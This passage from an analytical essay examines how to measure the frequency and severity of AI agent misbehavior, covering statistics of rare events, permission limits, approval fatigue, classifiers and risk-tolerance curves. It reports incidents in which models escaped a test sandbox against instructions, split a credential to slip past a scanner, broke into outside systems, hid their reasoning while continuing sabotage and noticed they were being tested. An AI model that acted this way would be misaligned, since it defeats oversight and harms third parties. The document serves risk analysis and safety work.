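If the samples from two models each contain about 1,000 examples of a misbehavior, the measured rates must differ by a factor of about 1.08 before the difference can be distinguished from noise. The factor rises to 1.26 with 100 examples and 2.1 with 10, so with 10 examples even a doubling could be noise. If a behavior occurs once in a million conversations, about 90% of samples of 100,000 conversations would contain no examples of it. By the rule of three, finding none in a sample of that size shows only, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about 3 in 100,000.

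The labels also become less reliable as the behavior gets rarer. Suppose a behavior occurs once in 100,000 replies and the labeling system wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000. Ten of every eleven flags will be false alarms, and the measured rate will be eleven times the true rate.

A larger sample would reduce both kinds of statistical noise, but the replayed conversations would still contain the tasks and permissions people gave to an older model. If users give a better model longer jobs and more access, a replay of last month's work will leave out the situations where the new model could do the most damage. OpenAI partly addressed this for coding agents by including its staff's sessions with a near-final version of Sol.

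### Failures that appeared only in use

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods, which had disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture. OpenAI gave some of its staff monitored access to it, and the model then failed in ways that the company's existing tests had not caught.

In one case, OpenAI staff had the model work on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and told it to post its results only on the company's internal chat. The contest's instructions said to post them on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a flaw in the isolated environment that was supposed to block outside access, then posted the results on GitHub. Earlier models had given up when they were blocked. OpenAI soon closed the post, but several contestants had already seen the method and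 used it in their own entries.

In another case, a scanner blocked the model from using a login credential. The model split the credential into two disguised pieces and reassembled them while its program ran, so the scanner never processed the whole credential. Checks on individual actions are weak against this because an unacceptable sequence can be made of steps that each look acceptable.

OpenAI paused internal use. It built new tests from the failures, trained the model to remember instructions over long sessions, and added a monitor that reviews whole sessions and can stop them. It then replayed some of the environments where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. When OpenAI published its account on July 20, 2026, limited access had been back for several weeks with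 no serious circumvention.

Something similar had happened with Mythos Preview. Anthropic held the first usable version back from most staff for a 24-hour safety review, which found no reason to keep holding it back. The company later admitted that it hadn't known how risky the early versions were when it first deployed them internally. Its automated tests didn't imitate long sessions on networked computers well, and those sessions were where the problems occurred. The think tank IST argues in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* that testing before release is still necessary but can't be the main means of control. Both companies' records support this, at least for agents that run for hours.

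### The rest of 2026

Anthropic's next models did not improve steadily on Mythos Preview. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.8 was similar to Mythos Preview on most alignment measures. It found that Claude Mythos 5, released in June, did slightly worse than Mythos Preview and still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to reach a user's goal. Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September, did better than Mythos 5 but slightly worse than Claude Opus 5, released in July.

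The company's risk ratings rose over the same period. In June, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the smaller Claude Sonnet 5 rated its alignment risk very low, though higher than for earlier Sonnet models. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 raised the rating for catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low" because uncertainty had grown after the incidents in which models reached outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The change therefore isn't evidence that Mythos 5.1 itself behaves worse. Monitoring of internal use found that it worked around safety controls in fewer than one in 10,000 outputs, always to finish a user's task.

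Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the next version on November 9. Fable and Mythos are the same model, but Fable has stronger safeguards against misuse. The risk rating stayed at "low". In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agreed with the rating but complained that such ratings ultimately rest on impressions.

In the same autumn, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, after the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). According to the Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorized to do. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Misbehavior became much less frequent from Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview, but GPT-5.6 and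 the shelved model give reason to doubt that each new model misbehaves less often than the one before.

### Do any of these tests measure the harm per misbehavior?

None of them estimates an average loss in money or any other unit. Anthropic's destructive-action test counts a deleted scratch file and a deleted database as one failure each. OpenAI's scale separates mild from serious behavior, but its top level depends on why the model acted. An agent that carelessly deleted every customer's records would score 3, while a trivial act of sabotage would score 4 if it were part of a plan. Level 3 has no upper limit on damage, so two models with the same number of level 3 actions could differ a thousandfold in the harm they do.

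Near misses are also hard to grade. OpenAI lists several low-severity incidents that its new safeguards missed, including a command that would have stopped every program the long-running model was allowed to stop on one machine. The command timed out and did nothing. The low rating fits that outcome, but the outcome was a matter of luck, and the same command could have been harmful on a machine with important work.

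Some tests do measure what a model does after it starts to misbehave, which affects how long people take to notice. Anthropic compared how destructive models were in simulated sessions with how honestly they reported it. In these sessions, Opus 4.6 and an early version of Mythos Preview sometimes failed to fully disclose a destructive action, but the final version never failed to.

Outside testers got a less reassuring result when they placed models partway through an attempt to sabotage AI safety research. The final Mythos Preview continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, compared with 3% for Opus 4.6. When it continued, its visible output misrepresented its reasoning 65% of the time, compared with 5% for Opus 4.6. The testers had written the start of the sabotage, and neither model began any on its own, so this behavior may never come up in practice. Still, it is an example of a model that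 misbehaved less often by most measures but was much harder to catch after something had gone wrong.

### Do models take more care when more is at stake?

If they do, the misbehavior rate and severity move in opposite directions, and the simple product of averages overstates the expected loss. The most direct evidence comes from OpenAI's test of whether models ask users to confirm an action before taking it. These are the scores in OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6:

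| Type of action | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Financial transaction | 100% | 98% |
| High-stakes communication | 98% | 99% |
| General | 94% | 93% |

Sol failed in 2% of the cases involving money and 7% of the general ones. Even with that lower failure rate, the expected loss would be higher for a payment than for a general action if a wrong payment did more than 3.5 times as much damage. To keep the expected loss per action constant, a model's misbehavior rate has to fall by the same factor that severity rises. For example, a model that gets 7% of $100 decisions wrong would have to get only 0.007% of $100,000 decisions wrong.

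The models also had a written policy on when to ask, so their scores may show only that they can recognize a payment and follow the rule for payments, not that they can tell a $5 payment from a $50,000 one.

Other evidence suggests that models respond to their own estimate of the stakes. Anthropic reports that, in tests of honesty under pressure, Mythos 5.1 was more likely than recent Claude models to state something false on instruction when it judged that the falsehood would do little harm. The final version of Mythos Preview still took reckless shortcuts in many lower-stakes settings, but Anthropic no longer saw severe ones. The model may have been more careful when the stakes were high, or opportunities for severe shortcuts may be rarer.

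Care of this kind helps only if the model estimates the stakes correctly. Sol presumably underestimated the risk of destroying someone's work when it cleared the wrong three machines. Recognizing a violation doesn't always stop a model either. Anthropic examined Mythos Preview's internal activity during unwanted actions and regularly found signs that the model represented those actions as rule violations or security risks.

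### Can simulated stakes show it?

Developers simulate high-stakes situations because testing a model on something like a real payment system would put it at risk, but models often notice the simulation. Anthropic examined Mythos Preview's internal activity and found that the model considered the possibility of a test in about 29% of the transcripts from its main set of behavioral tests. The figures for later models use a stricter measure, the share of transcripts in which awareness of a test shaped a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) puts that share at 32% for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. The post criticizes Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behavior.

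To set a rough limit on how much tests understate misbehavior, suppose Mythos 5.2 behaves perfectly whenever awareness of a test shapes its choices, and otherwise behaves as it would in real use. Only 57% of test transcripts would then show its real behavior, so its true misbehavior rate would be 1/0.57, or about 1.75, times the measured one. That gap would be tolerable, but the scenarios with the highest stakes, which matter most for expected loss, probably look the most staged. If the model recognized 95% of those as tests and behaved perfectly in them, its true misbehavior rate in such scenarios would be 20 times the measured one.

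Awareness could also bias the results the other way, because a model that thinks nothing is real may be less careful. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems during hacking exercises. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. Anthropic considers such behavior unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs the model to carry out a cyberattack.

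The misbehavior rate in these cases depends almost entirely on which situations are counted. Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no further case as severe as those four. But Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a hacking test by the UK's AI Security Institute, with internet access deliberately switched on, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions that affected real people or organizations in 9 of 43 runs. A model can misbehave very rarely on average and still do so in about a fifth of the cases where it has the means to cause harm and a task that pushes it toward harm.

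When a developer monitors its own staff's use of a model, the work is real, so staging isn't a problem. The stakes have mostly been lost computing jobs, leaked research and a few deleted machines. Developers have no comparable record of how the same models behave when they control a large bank account or a hospital's network.

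## Can limits on permissions keep the worst case small?

The optimistic reply to the argument about severity is that how much damage a mistake can do is partly a design choice. Developers don't know how a model would behave with control of a large bank account, but a company can choose not to give it that control. Organizations have long limited what one fallible employee or faulty program can do. For example, shops keep little cash in the till, and banks ask for a second signature on large transfers.

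Understanding AI's *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard* argues that agents should be easier to limit than people. An employee does many kinds of work in a week, so overly tight limits on access interfere with that work. With an agent, the owner can make a separate copy for each task, put it in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) with only the files it needs, and delete it if the result is bad. If owners do this, a more reliable model makes fewer mistakes, and each mistake can do no more damage than before.

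### How each limit reduces the loss

Most of the usual limits reduce one or two of the five parts of severity: reach, speed, the time until someone notices, the share of the damage that nobody can undo, and spread.

Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its task requires, which limits what a mistake can affect. IET's *AI safety switches when AI can act and not just advise*, a post on an engineering institution's forum, gives the rule that an agent that drafts messages should not be able to send them. Spending caps limit how much money a mistake can lose. If test systems are separate from live ones, an agent that deletes a database during development deletes only a copy, but this doesn't help when the agent's job is to change the live system.

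Backups and delayed deletion let people undo more of the damage. With a nightly backup, a deletion destroys at most a day's work, provided that someone has tested restoring the backup and the agent can't delete it too. With delayed deletion, the system hides a deleted file but keeps it for, say, 30 days, so people have that long to notice the mistake even if the deletion took nine seconds.

Neither helps with a leak, because a password can't be made secret again once a stranger has seen it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports of agents misusing access to files. Of the cases with a known outcome, 31% were easy to repair, 29% took substantial effort, and 40% could not be fully repaired. The true share of permanent losses is probably lower, because people are more likely to post about a disaster than about a file they quickly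 restored.

Staged rollout limits how many people a faulty change affects before someone notices. In the earlier example, a shop overcharges 10,000 orders an hour by $1 each. Releasing the code to only 1% of customers at first would cut the loss from $10,000 an hour to $100. If CrowdStrike had sent its faulty update to 1% of the affected machines and waited, it would have crashed about 85,000 computers instead of 8.5 million. Rare faults can still get through. A day's trial on 1% of the shop's customers covers 2,400 orders, so a fault that affects one order in 10,000 has about a 21% chance of appearing.

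Automatic stops shorten the time an error can run. If Knight Capital had connected its $2 million limit to a control, the limit would have stopped the system in about a second, assuming the unwanted positions grew at their average rate.

Requiring approval makes harmful actions less frequent but, unlike the other limits, doesn't make them less severe. If a reviewer catches 90% of wrong $50,000 payments, the expected loss falls by 90%, but the worst case is still $50,000.

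### Two limits on a purchasing agent

Suppose the purchasing agent from the earlier example has a $500,000 account, which a person checks once a day. The agent might repeat a wrong $50 payment every minute, or misread one amount and send the whole balance. The owner can add an automatic stop that halts the agent after 20 payments in an hour until a person has looked. The owner can also cap spending at $5,000 a day.

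| Limits in place | Loss from one wrong $50 payment a minute | Most it can lose in one payment |
|---|---|---|
| Daily check only | $72,000 | $500,000 |
| Daily check and automatic stop | $1,000 | $500,000 |
| Daily check and spending cap | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| All three | $1,000 | $5,000 |

The stop works better against fast repetition but doesn't help against a single large payment. As long as the daily check catches every error, the two limits together reduce the worst case a hundredfold, and the owner can calculate this without knowing how often the agent misbehaves or the tail index of its losses. Without the cap, an agent that emptied the account once a century would lose an average of $5,000 a year, as much as a capped agent that hit its limit once a year.

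The stop doesn't prevent slower errors. At 19 wrong $50 payments an hour, an agent with no spending cap would lose $22,800 in a day. Even with both limits, an agent that makes one wrong payment an hour loses $1,200 a day without triggering either. If the payments look ordinary and the daily check misses them for 30 days, the loss is $36,000. A monthly budget would reduce that loss, but somebody still has to notice the wrong payments.

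### Will high-stakes uses adopt agents slowly?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a reason to expect owners to use such limits where they matter most. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they write that AI methods can improve quickly, but they expect adoption to take decades. A program can learn chess by losing millions of games. Self-driving cars can't learn by crashing, so their developers had to prove each version on a limited scale before expanding, which took over two decades. Narayanan and Kapoor expect other uses where mistakes can do serious harm to develop in the same way.

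Narayanan and Kapoor also expect companies with poor control of their AI to do badly in the market. Among self-driving companies, the cautious Waymo came out ahead, while Cruise lost its license and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. This is a small sample, and Narayanan and Kapoor offer social media as a case where the market failed, because harms were hard to trace to a particular product and the companies didn't bear the consequences. The market may correct some agent mistakes but not others, since a wrong payment is easier to trace than a leaked inbox that leads to a fraud two years later.

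Narayanan and Kapoor prefer least privilege, reversible actions, monitoring, and circuit breakers that halt a system when it crosses a safety threshold. They don't rely on a person approving every action because they think that either the person ends up approving actions without checking them or the system loses out to a less safe competitor.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan kept the main argument. They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of its effects will depend on how fast people and organizations change. They want a broad set of defenses centered on society's resilience, with model alignment as only one part.

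The argument is strongest for hospitals, banks and aircraft makers, where many people are involved in adopting a new system. It is weaker for permissions, because a software company can change those for all its customers with one update. On August 14, 2026, Anthropic made automated approval the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans, for users who hadn't chosen another setting. The change didn't require customers to redesign anything. Anthropic gave its large business customers more time to review it, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, but planned to extend the default to them within about a month.

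Regulation may also slow high-stakes adoption less than seemed likely in 2025. According to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*, European Union lawmakers provisionally agreed to delay several major AI Act deadlines for high-risk systems. *AI is not normal technology*, a published reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, objects that a gradual start doesn't show that AI will keep behaving like past technologies. The reasoning is fair, but it isn't evidence that high-stakes adoption has been fast.

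### Do people read what they approve?

Companies often rely on human approval for actions that other limits can't make safe. In an experiment described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers do coding work with an agent that asked permission for its actions. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

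If real owners did no better than the testers, approval would prevent about a seventh of the expected loss from such commands. Owners may well do better, because the testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose. Anthropic was also making the case for a product that replaces human approval, but its figures from ordinary use are consistent with the test. Users approve 97% of requests for single actions, which could mean that most requests are harmless, but they reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. People apparently do object when they get one readable proposal instead of a stream of commands.

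Carelessness is only part of the explanation. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices did this more often than the others, so awareness of the danger is evidently not enough to prevent it. The sample was not representative, and the developers reported their own habits.

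In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. How closely practitioners checked an agent depended partly on time pressure and their trust in it. The researchers warn designers not to treat repeated approval as a sign of what users want, because it may only reflect fatigue. They also cite an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Most of the actions that overstepped the agent's task went ahead because a person explicitly approved them.

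Asking for approval more often can therefore make people less safe, even though it looks safer on paper. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a system that asks a person about five actions with one that asks about hundreds. In the second, the reviewer has stopped reading by the time the dangerous request comes up. Requiring approval only for irreversible actions should help. At the rates in Anthropic's experiment, a fresh reviewer catches more than three times as many dangerous commands as a tired one, but still misses about five in six.

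The form of an approval request could matter as much as the number of requests. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes how Amazon's agent platform offers simple confirmation for straightforward actions and, for others, hands control to a person who can change the details or add information first. Correcting a detail, such as an amount, usually requires the person to read it.

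### Letting another model approve

Anthropic's alternative is a classifier, an AI model that checks each action and blocks those that seem destructive, irreversible or aimed at outside systems. It blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands from the experiment, or 89%. The expected loss from the commands that got through would be about an eighth of what it was with human approval.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different work.

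Adding human review to the classifier would hardly have helped, since the testers caught only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier allowed. They caught a smaller share of these than of dangerous commands overall, which suggests that the commands the classifier misses also tend to look harmless to people.

The coding tool Cursor made a similar change. In Gomes and McPeak's *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, the company reports that its classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews. The agent then usually finds a safer way to continue, and the user is interrupted in only about 7% of conversations.

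A classifier is still a form of approval, so it changes how often bad actions happen but not how much damage the worst one can do. Many customers also share the same classifier, so a blind spot in it affects every agent that depends on it, whereas tired humans miss different things on different days. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves. This is consistent with its experiment, because someone checking one change they know is important is more likely to catch a mistake than a tester on the fiftieth request.

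### Why owners loosen their limits

Limits on permissions get in the way of work. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxes safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability. In 41 of the reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, the sandbox was a poor fit for the task. Some sandboxes blocked ordinary work such as running tests, and repeated offers to rerun the command without protection pushed users to turn the sandbox off. Gomes and McPeak write that some of Cursor's business customers previously had about 40% of their agents' actions blocked.

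Many users remove the limits. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed permission checks or told the agent to stop asking about system commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

An owner may also think a limit is tighter than it is. Gomes and McPeak note that agents on a developer's own computer often run close to stored credentials and have access to live systems. A sandbox doesn't protect a password stored inside it. In 42% of the cases where Zhong and colleagues assessed the damage, it extended beyond the project the agent was working on.

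Competition could add to the pressure. *Keeping AI agents under control* quotes the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, among others, who worry that organizations will have to cut back on human checks or lose to rivals that do. The article replies that banks and drug companies could already move faster with less oversight but choose not to, because a serious mistake would harm them more than the delay does. It also argues that execution usually takes much longer than review. If a factory takes a year to build, a week spent reviewing the plans adds only about 2% to the time.

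This is convincing for factories but less so for software, where execution takes seconds. A one-day review makes a five-minute code change take almost 300 times as long. Anthropic reports that business users of automated approval complete about 25% more code changes than others. Automated approval may not be the cause, since the most enthusiastic developers may have adopted it first, but managers who see the figure will still be tempted to adopt it.

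Better models give a careful company a reason to raise its limits as well as to grant new permissions. Suppose a $5,000 cap delays enough legitimate orders to cost the company $7,200 a year in staff time, and a $50,000 cap would remove that cost. Suppose also that the agent's rare serious errors each cost the full amount of the cap. If they happen once every two years, the higher cap adds $22,500 a year to the expected loss, which is more than it saves. If a better model makes them once every ten years, the higher cap adds only $4,500 a year, so the company raises it. Serious errors are then five times rarer, but the expected loss from them rises from $2,500 to $5,000 a year, and the worst case is ten times larger.

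Better-designed limits can reduce this conflict. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds an agent's changes in a separate layer until the user accepts them, and lets the agent inspect and undo what its commands did. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded 99% of the time, the same rate as with the usual protections, and interrupted users less. On 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight, and the user could still reject the changes in the other three. Eleven tasks is a small sample, and the method covers only files.

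Good limits may lead owners to delegate more. When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would make them grant more autonomy, they asked for agents that are bounded, observable or reversible in more than half of their responses. Delegating more is harmless while the agent edits files that anyone can restore, but it becomes dangerous if people get used to undoing the agent's mistakes and then give it a task whose effects can't be undone.

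### Harm that no single owner can cap

A spending cap protects the company's account but doesn't protect the people its agent deals with. An agent that can spend at most $5,000 can still email a customer list to the wrong address. Some users supervise their agents more closely when other people could be affected. An engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* uses automated approval for all of his own coding but reviews each step himself when the work touches other teams.

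An agent's mistake may harm people or organizations that have no relationship with its owner. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) reports that models reached other organizations' systems during developers' tests, and that one intrusion went unnoticed for months. Those organizations had not given the models any permissions they could restrict, so they could rely only on their own security.

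Acemoglu and Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* models how companies adopt a powerful technology that might turn out to be harmful. It finds that adoption is inefficient when companies don't bear all the damage to society, and that a rule treating every sector alike helps but generally doesn't solve the problem. The same problem arises when an owner chooses a loss cap but bears only part of the damage.

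Even well-chosen spending caps can allow a large total loss. If a faulty model update makes purchasing agents at 10,000 companies each spend up to a $5,000 cap, the total is $50 million, even though every cap worked as intended. The caps still help a great deal, since without them the total could be $5 billion if each company's account held $500,000. No single company can reduce the $50 million much, but the model's provider can by releasing updates to a few customers first and by being able to stop all the agents at once.

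Narayanan and Kapoor accept that an agent controlling almost every consumer device could cause catastrophic data loss. They regard this as a problem of concentrated power and recommend decentralization. Using many providers would limit the damage from one provider's fault, as long as the providers' models don't fail in the same ways.

### Restricting the strongest models

Limits on permissions are least dependable for the most capable models. A reader of *Keeping AI agents under control* objected that a sandbox works only if the agent can't break out of it, and human approval only if the agent can't talk people into approving. The author gives this objection little weight because he or she doesn't expect superintelligence. But the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face weren't superintelligent, and they still got out of their test environment.

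Developers can limit who may use such models. With fewer users, the models take fewer actions and fewer owners set permissions badly, and a developer can check each customer's safeguards before granting access. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that people at both companies are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use. Outsiders might then get some of the benefits through products for business, science or mathematics.

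An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility starts in training and includes its own use of models. The Hugging Face break-in supports this, since Mills lists it among the incidents that unreleased models caused. A model used inside its developer may also work on the company's code, its computing clusters and the training of later models. If restricting a model to internal use cuts its actions to 1% of what they would otherwise be, but a misbehavior there does 100 times as much damage, the expected damage is unchanged.

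Restrictions on access to highly capable models may not last, either. Kapoor and colleagues expect these models to remain widely available, so they want defenses that don't depend on such restrictions. Tested backups and spending caps qualify, because a company can put them in place before it knows which model its agents will run on.

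## What should be measured besides the number of incidents?

An owner who has capped an agent's spending and tested the backups still needs to know whether the remaining risk is growing. Measures that account for the size of losses can show this better than a count of incidents, but most of them become unreliable when there are few large losses.

### Twenty incidents, then ten

Suppose a company's agents perform a million actions a year and cause 20 incidents in year one and 10 in year two. The losses are invented:

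| Loss per incident | Incidents, year one | Incidents, year two | At least this costly, year one | At least this costly, year two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 12 | 5 | 20 | 10 |
| $1,000 | 5 | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| $10,000 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| $50,000 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $200,000 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The total loss is the sum of the individual losses:

*L* = *x*₁ + *x*₂ + … + *x*ₙ

The total loss rises from $76,200 in the first year to $222,500 in the second, while the number of incidents halves. But one incident causes 90% of the second year's loss. Without each year's worst incident, the total is $26,200 in the first year and $22,500 in the second. The total loss is the right figure for the accounts but a poor forecast of the next year's loss.

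The rate by severity level is the number of incidents in each size class divided by the number of actions:

*r*ₖ = *n*ₖ / actions

Incidents below $1,000 fall from 12 to 5 per million actions, and those from $1,000 to $9,999 fall from 5 to 2, while those of $10,000 or more stay at 3. The company's agents seem to have become better at avoiding small mistakes but not large ones, though three large incidents in a year are too few to be sure, because they would fit a true rate anywhere from about 0.6 to 8.8 per million. To have an 80% chance of detecting a halving in large incidents, the company would need nearly 50 of them in the first year.

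Severity levels, such as OpenAI's 0 to 4, also work for harm that has no price, but only if raters agree. *AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that curators of the AI Incident Database often rate the same incident differently because they have incomplete information.

Medicine has used this kind of measure successfully. Trout and colleagues describe how American malpractice insurers and anesthesiologists pooled their claims to find out what was going wrong. Deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s. The share of claims involving death or permanent brain damage fell from 56% to 32%, so the mix of injuries also became less severe. The average payment per paid claim rose over the same period, so anyone tracking only that figure would have thought anesthesia was getting more dangerous.

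The last two columns of the table give the exceedance curve, here as a yearly frequency:

*F*(*x*) = number of incidents per year that cost *x* or more

The second year's curve is lower for small losses, the same at $10,000 and $50,000, and higher at $200,000. A company that could not survive a $200,000 loss would care most about the large-loss end of the curve, which is the least reliable part. The first year's curve showed a frequency of zero for a $200,000 loss, but one happened the next year. Twenty losses are also far too few to extend the curve past the largest one.

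Expected shortfall is the average of the worst few percent of losses. If *k* is the chosen percentage of the *n* incidents, then

expected shortfall = (sum of the *k* largest losses) / *k*

The expected shortfall for the worst 10% of incidents is $30,000 in year one (two incidents) and $200,000 in year two, where a single incident determines the figure. The measure can also rise when the agents improve. If the company had prevented all 12 of the $100 incidents in year one, the worst 10% of the remaining eight would be less than one incident, so the expected shortfall would rise from $30,000 to $50,000.

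Averaging the losses from a fixed number of the worst incidents each year avoids this problem. The two worst incidents cost an average of $30,000 in year one and $105,000 in year two. Banks and insurers more often average the total losses of the worst 1% of years. Nobody has a hundred years of data on agent losses, so a company would have to simulate those years from an assumed incident rate and severity.

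For a few dozen incidents, the most useful of the four measures is probably the rate by severity level, reported with a list of the largest losses. The lower levels contain enough incidents to show a trend, and the list includes the rare expensive ones.

### Measures that need no disaster

A near miss is a misbehavior that would have done serious harm if a safeguard or luck hadn't prevented it. Near misses are more common than disasters, so a company has more of them to count. Suppose an automatic check blocks 198 wrong payments of $50,000 in a year, and tests indicate that it misses 1% of such payments. The agents then attempted about 200 wrong payments, and about two got through, for an expected loss of $100,000. If the check misses 10% instead, about 22 got through.

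This estimate depends on the test being realistic, because the wrong payments that get past a check in practice tend to look normal. As with incidents, a rise in near misses may only reflect better reporting. Trout and colleagues want insurers to ask companies for their near-miss procedures. They also recommend a voluntary, anonymous government database, like the one NASA runs for aviation, so that companies can report mistakes without damaging their reputations.

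Owners can also measure how much damage their agents' permissions would allow. In a hypothetical company with 200 agents, a single misbehavior can cost at most $1,000 for 190 of them, $50,000 for nine, and $2 million for one. These maximum losses add up to $2.64 million, and one agent accounts for about three-quarters of that. If the company gives the nine middle agents the same access as the top one, the sum rises to $20.19 million. The company can see this rise in potential severity on the day it changes the permissions, before any incident occurs.

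A loss cap doesn't indicate how likely the loss is, but it combines well with a clean record. By the rule of three, after *n* actions with no misbehavior, one can say with 95% confidence that

expected loss per action ≤ (3/*n*) × loss cap

After 30,000 actions without an incident, and with losses capped at $5,000 per action, the expected loss is at most 50 cents per action, no matter how large losses could get without the cap. The formula depends on the rule's usual assumptions and on the cap holding, so it would have been useless for the OpenAI models that broke out of their test environment.

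Trout and colleagues suggest further measures that companies could collect continuously. Model providers could report how often a customer's agents take high-impact actions, such as financial transactions or changes to outside systems. Testers could attack an agent to find the most damage it can do, or corrupt one agent in a group and measure how far the error spreads. An owner can count the agents that break the "rule of two", which says an agent should have at most two of three abilities: reading untrusted material, accessing private data, and communicating externally or making important internal changes. An agent with all three can read a malicious web page and then send a customer list to the page's author.

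### Tolerances for dams and chemical plants

Engineers who work with rare disasters often set a separate limit for each size of accident. They draw an F–N curve, an exceedance curve for deaths, where *F* is the expected number of accidents per year that kill *N* or more people. The regulator then draws a line that the curve should stay below:

*F*(*N*) ≤ *C* / *N*^*a*

On a graph with logarithmic scales, this is a straight line with a slope of −*a*. An accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times rarer when *a* is 1, and a hundred times rarer when *a* is 2.

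The Australian National Committee on Large Dams used a slope of −1 in its 2003 guidelines for existing dams. For decades, the Netherlands used a slope of −2 as its guide value for plants that handle dangerous substances.

| Deaths | Highest yearly frequency, existing Australian dams | Highest yearly frequency, Dutch plants |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 100 or more | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |
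| 1,000 or more | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 billion |

A slope of −1 allows accidents that kill 100 to 1,000 people to contribute as many expected deaths as those that kill 10 to 100. A slope of −2 allows them to contribute only a tenth as many, so the Dutch line reflects a strong aversion to mass-casualty events. The Australian line becomes flat at 100 deaths because the committee doubted that engineers could demonstrate a lower probability of failure for an existing dam. That doubt applies even more strongly to a limit of one in a billion years, because no operating record could confirm that it had been met.

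Evans and Verlander (1997), in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, objected that such lines can lead to inconsistent decisions. A plant that slightly exceeds the line at 100 deaths fails even if it is far below the line everywhere else, while a plant just below the line at every point passes, though it may kill more people on average. Evans and Verlander preferred to weigh all possible outcomes together. Their objection is a good reason to use the line alongside the expected loss, not in place of it.

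A company could draw the same kind of line in dollars. Suppose it tolerates ten incidents a year of $1,000 or more. With a slope of −1, it would tolerate one a year of $10,000 or more and one every ten years of $100,000 or more. The agents in the example had six incidents of $10,000 or more in two years, three times the tolerated number. Agents exactly on the line would have six or more less than 2% of the time, so these agents are very probably over it. The single $200,000 loss is weaker evidence, because agents exactly on the line would have an 18% chance of at least one loss of $100,000 or more in two years.

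### How carmakers classify a fault

ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electronic systems in road vehicles, sets tolerances without estimating a loss. Engineers rate each hazard in three ways:

- **Severity** runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening injuries that people may not survive, or death).
- **Exposure** runs from E0 (incredibly rare) to E4 (more than about 10% of driving time, in the usual reading). It measures how often the car is in a situation where the fault would be dangerous.
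- **Controllability** runs from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (fewer than 90% of drivers could avoid harm).

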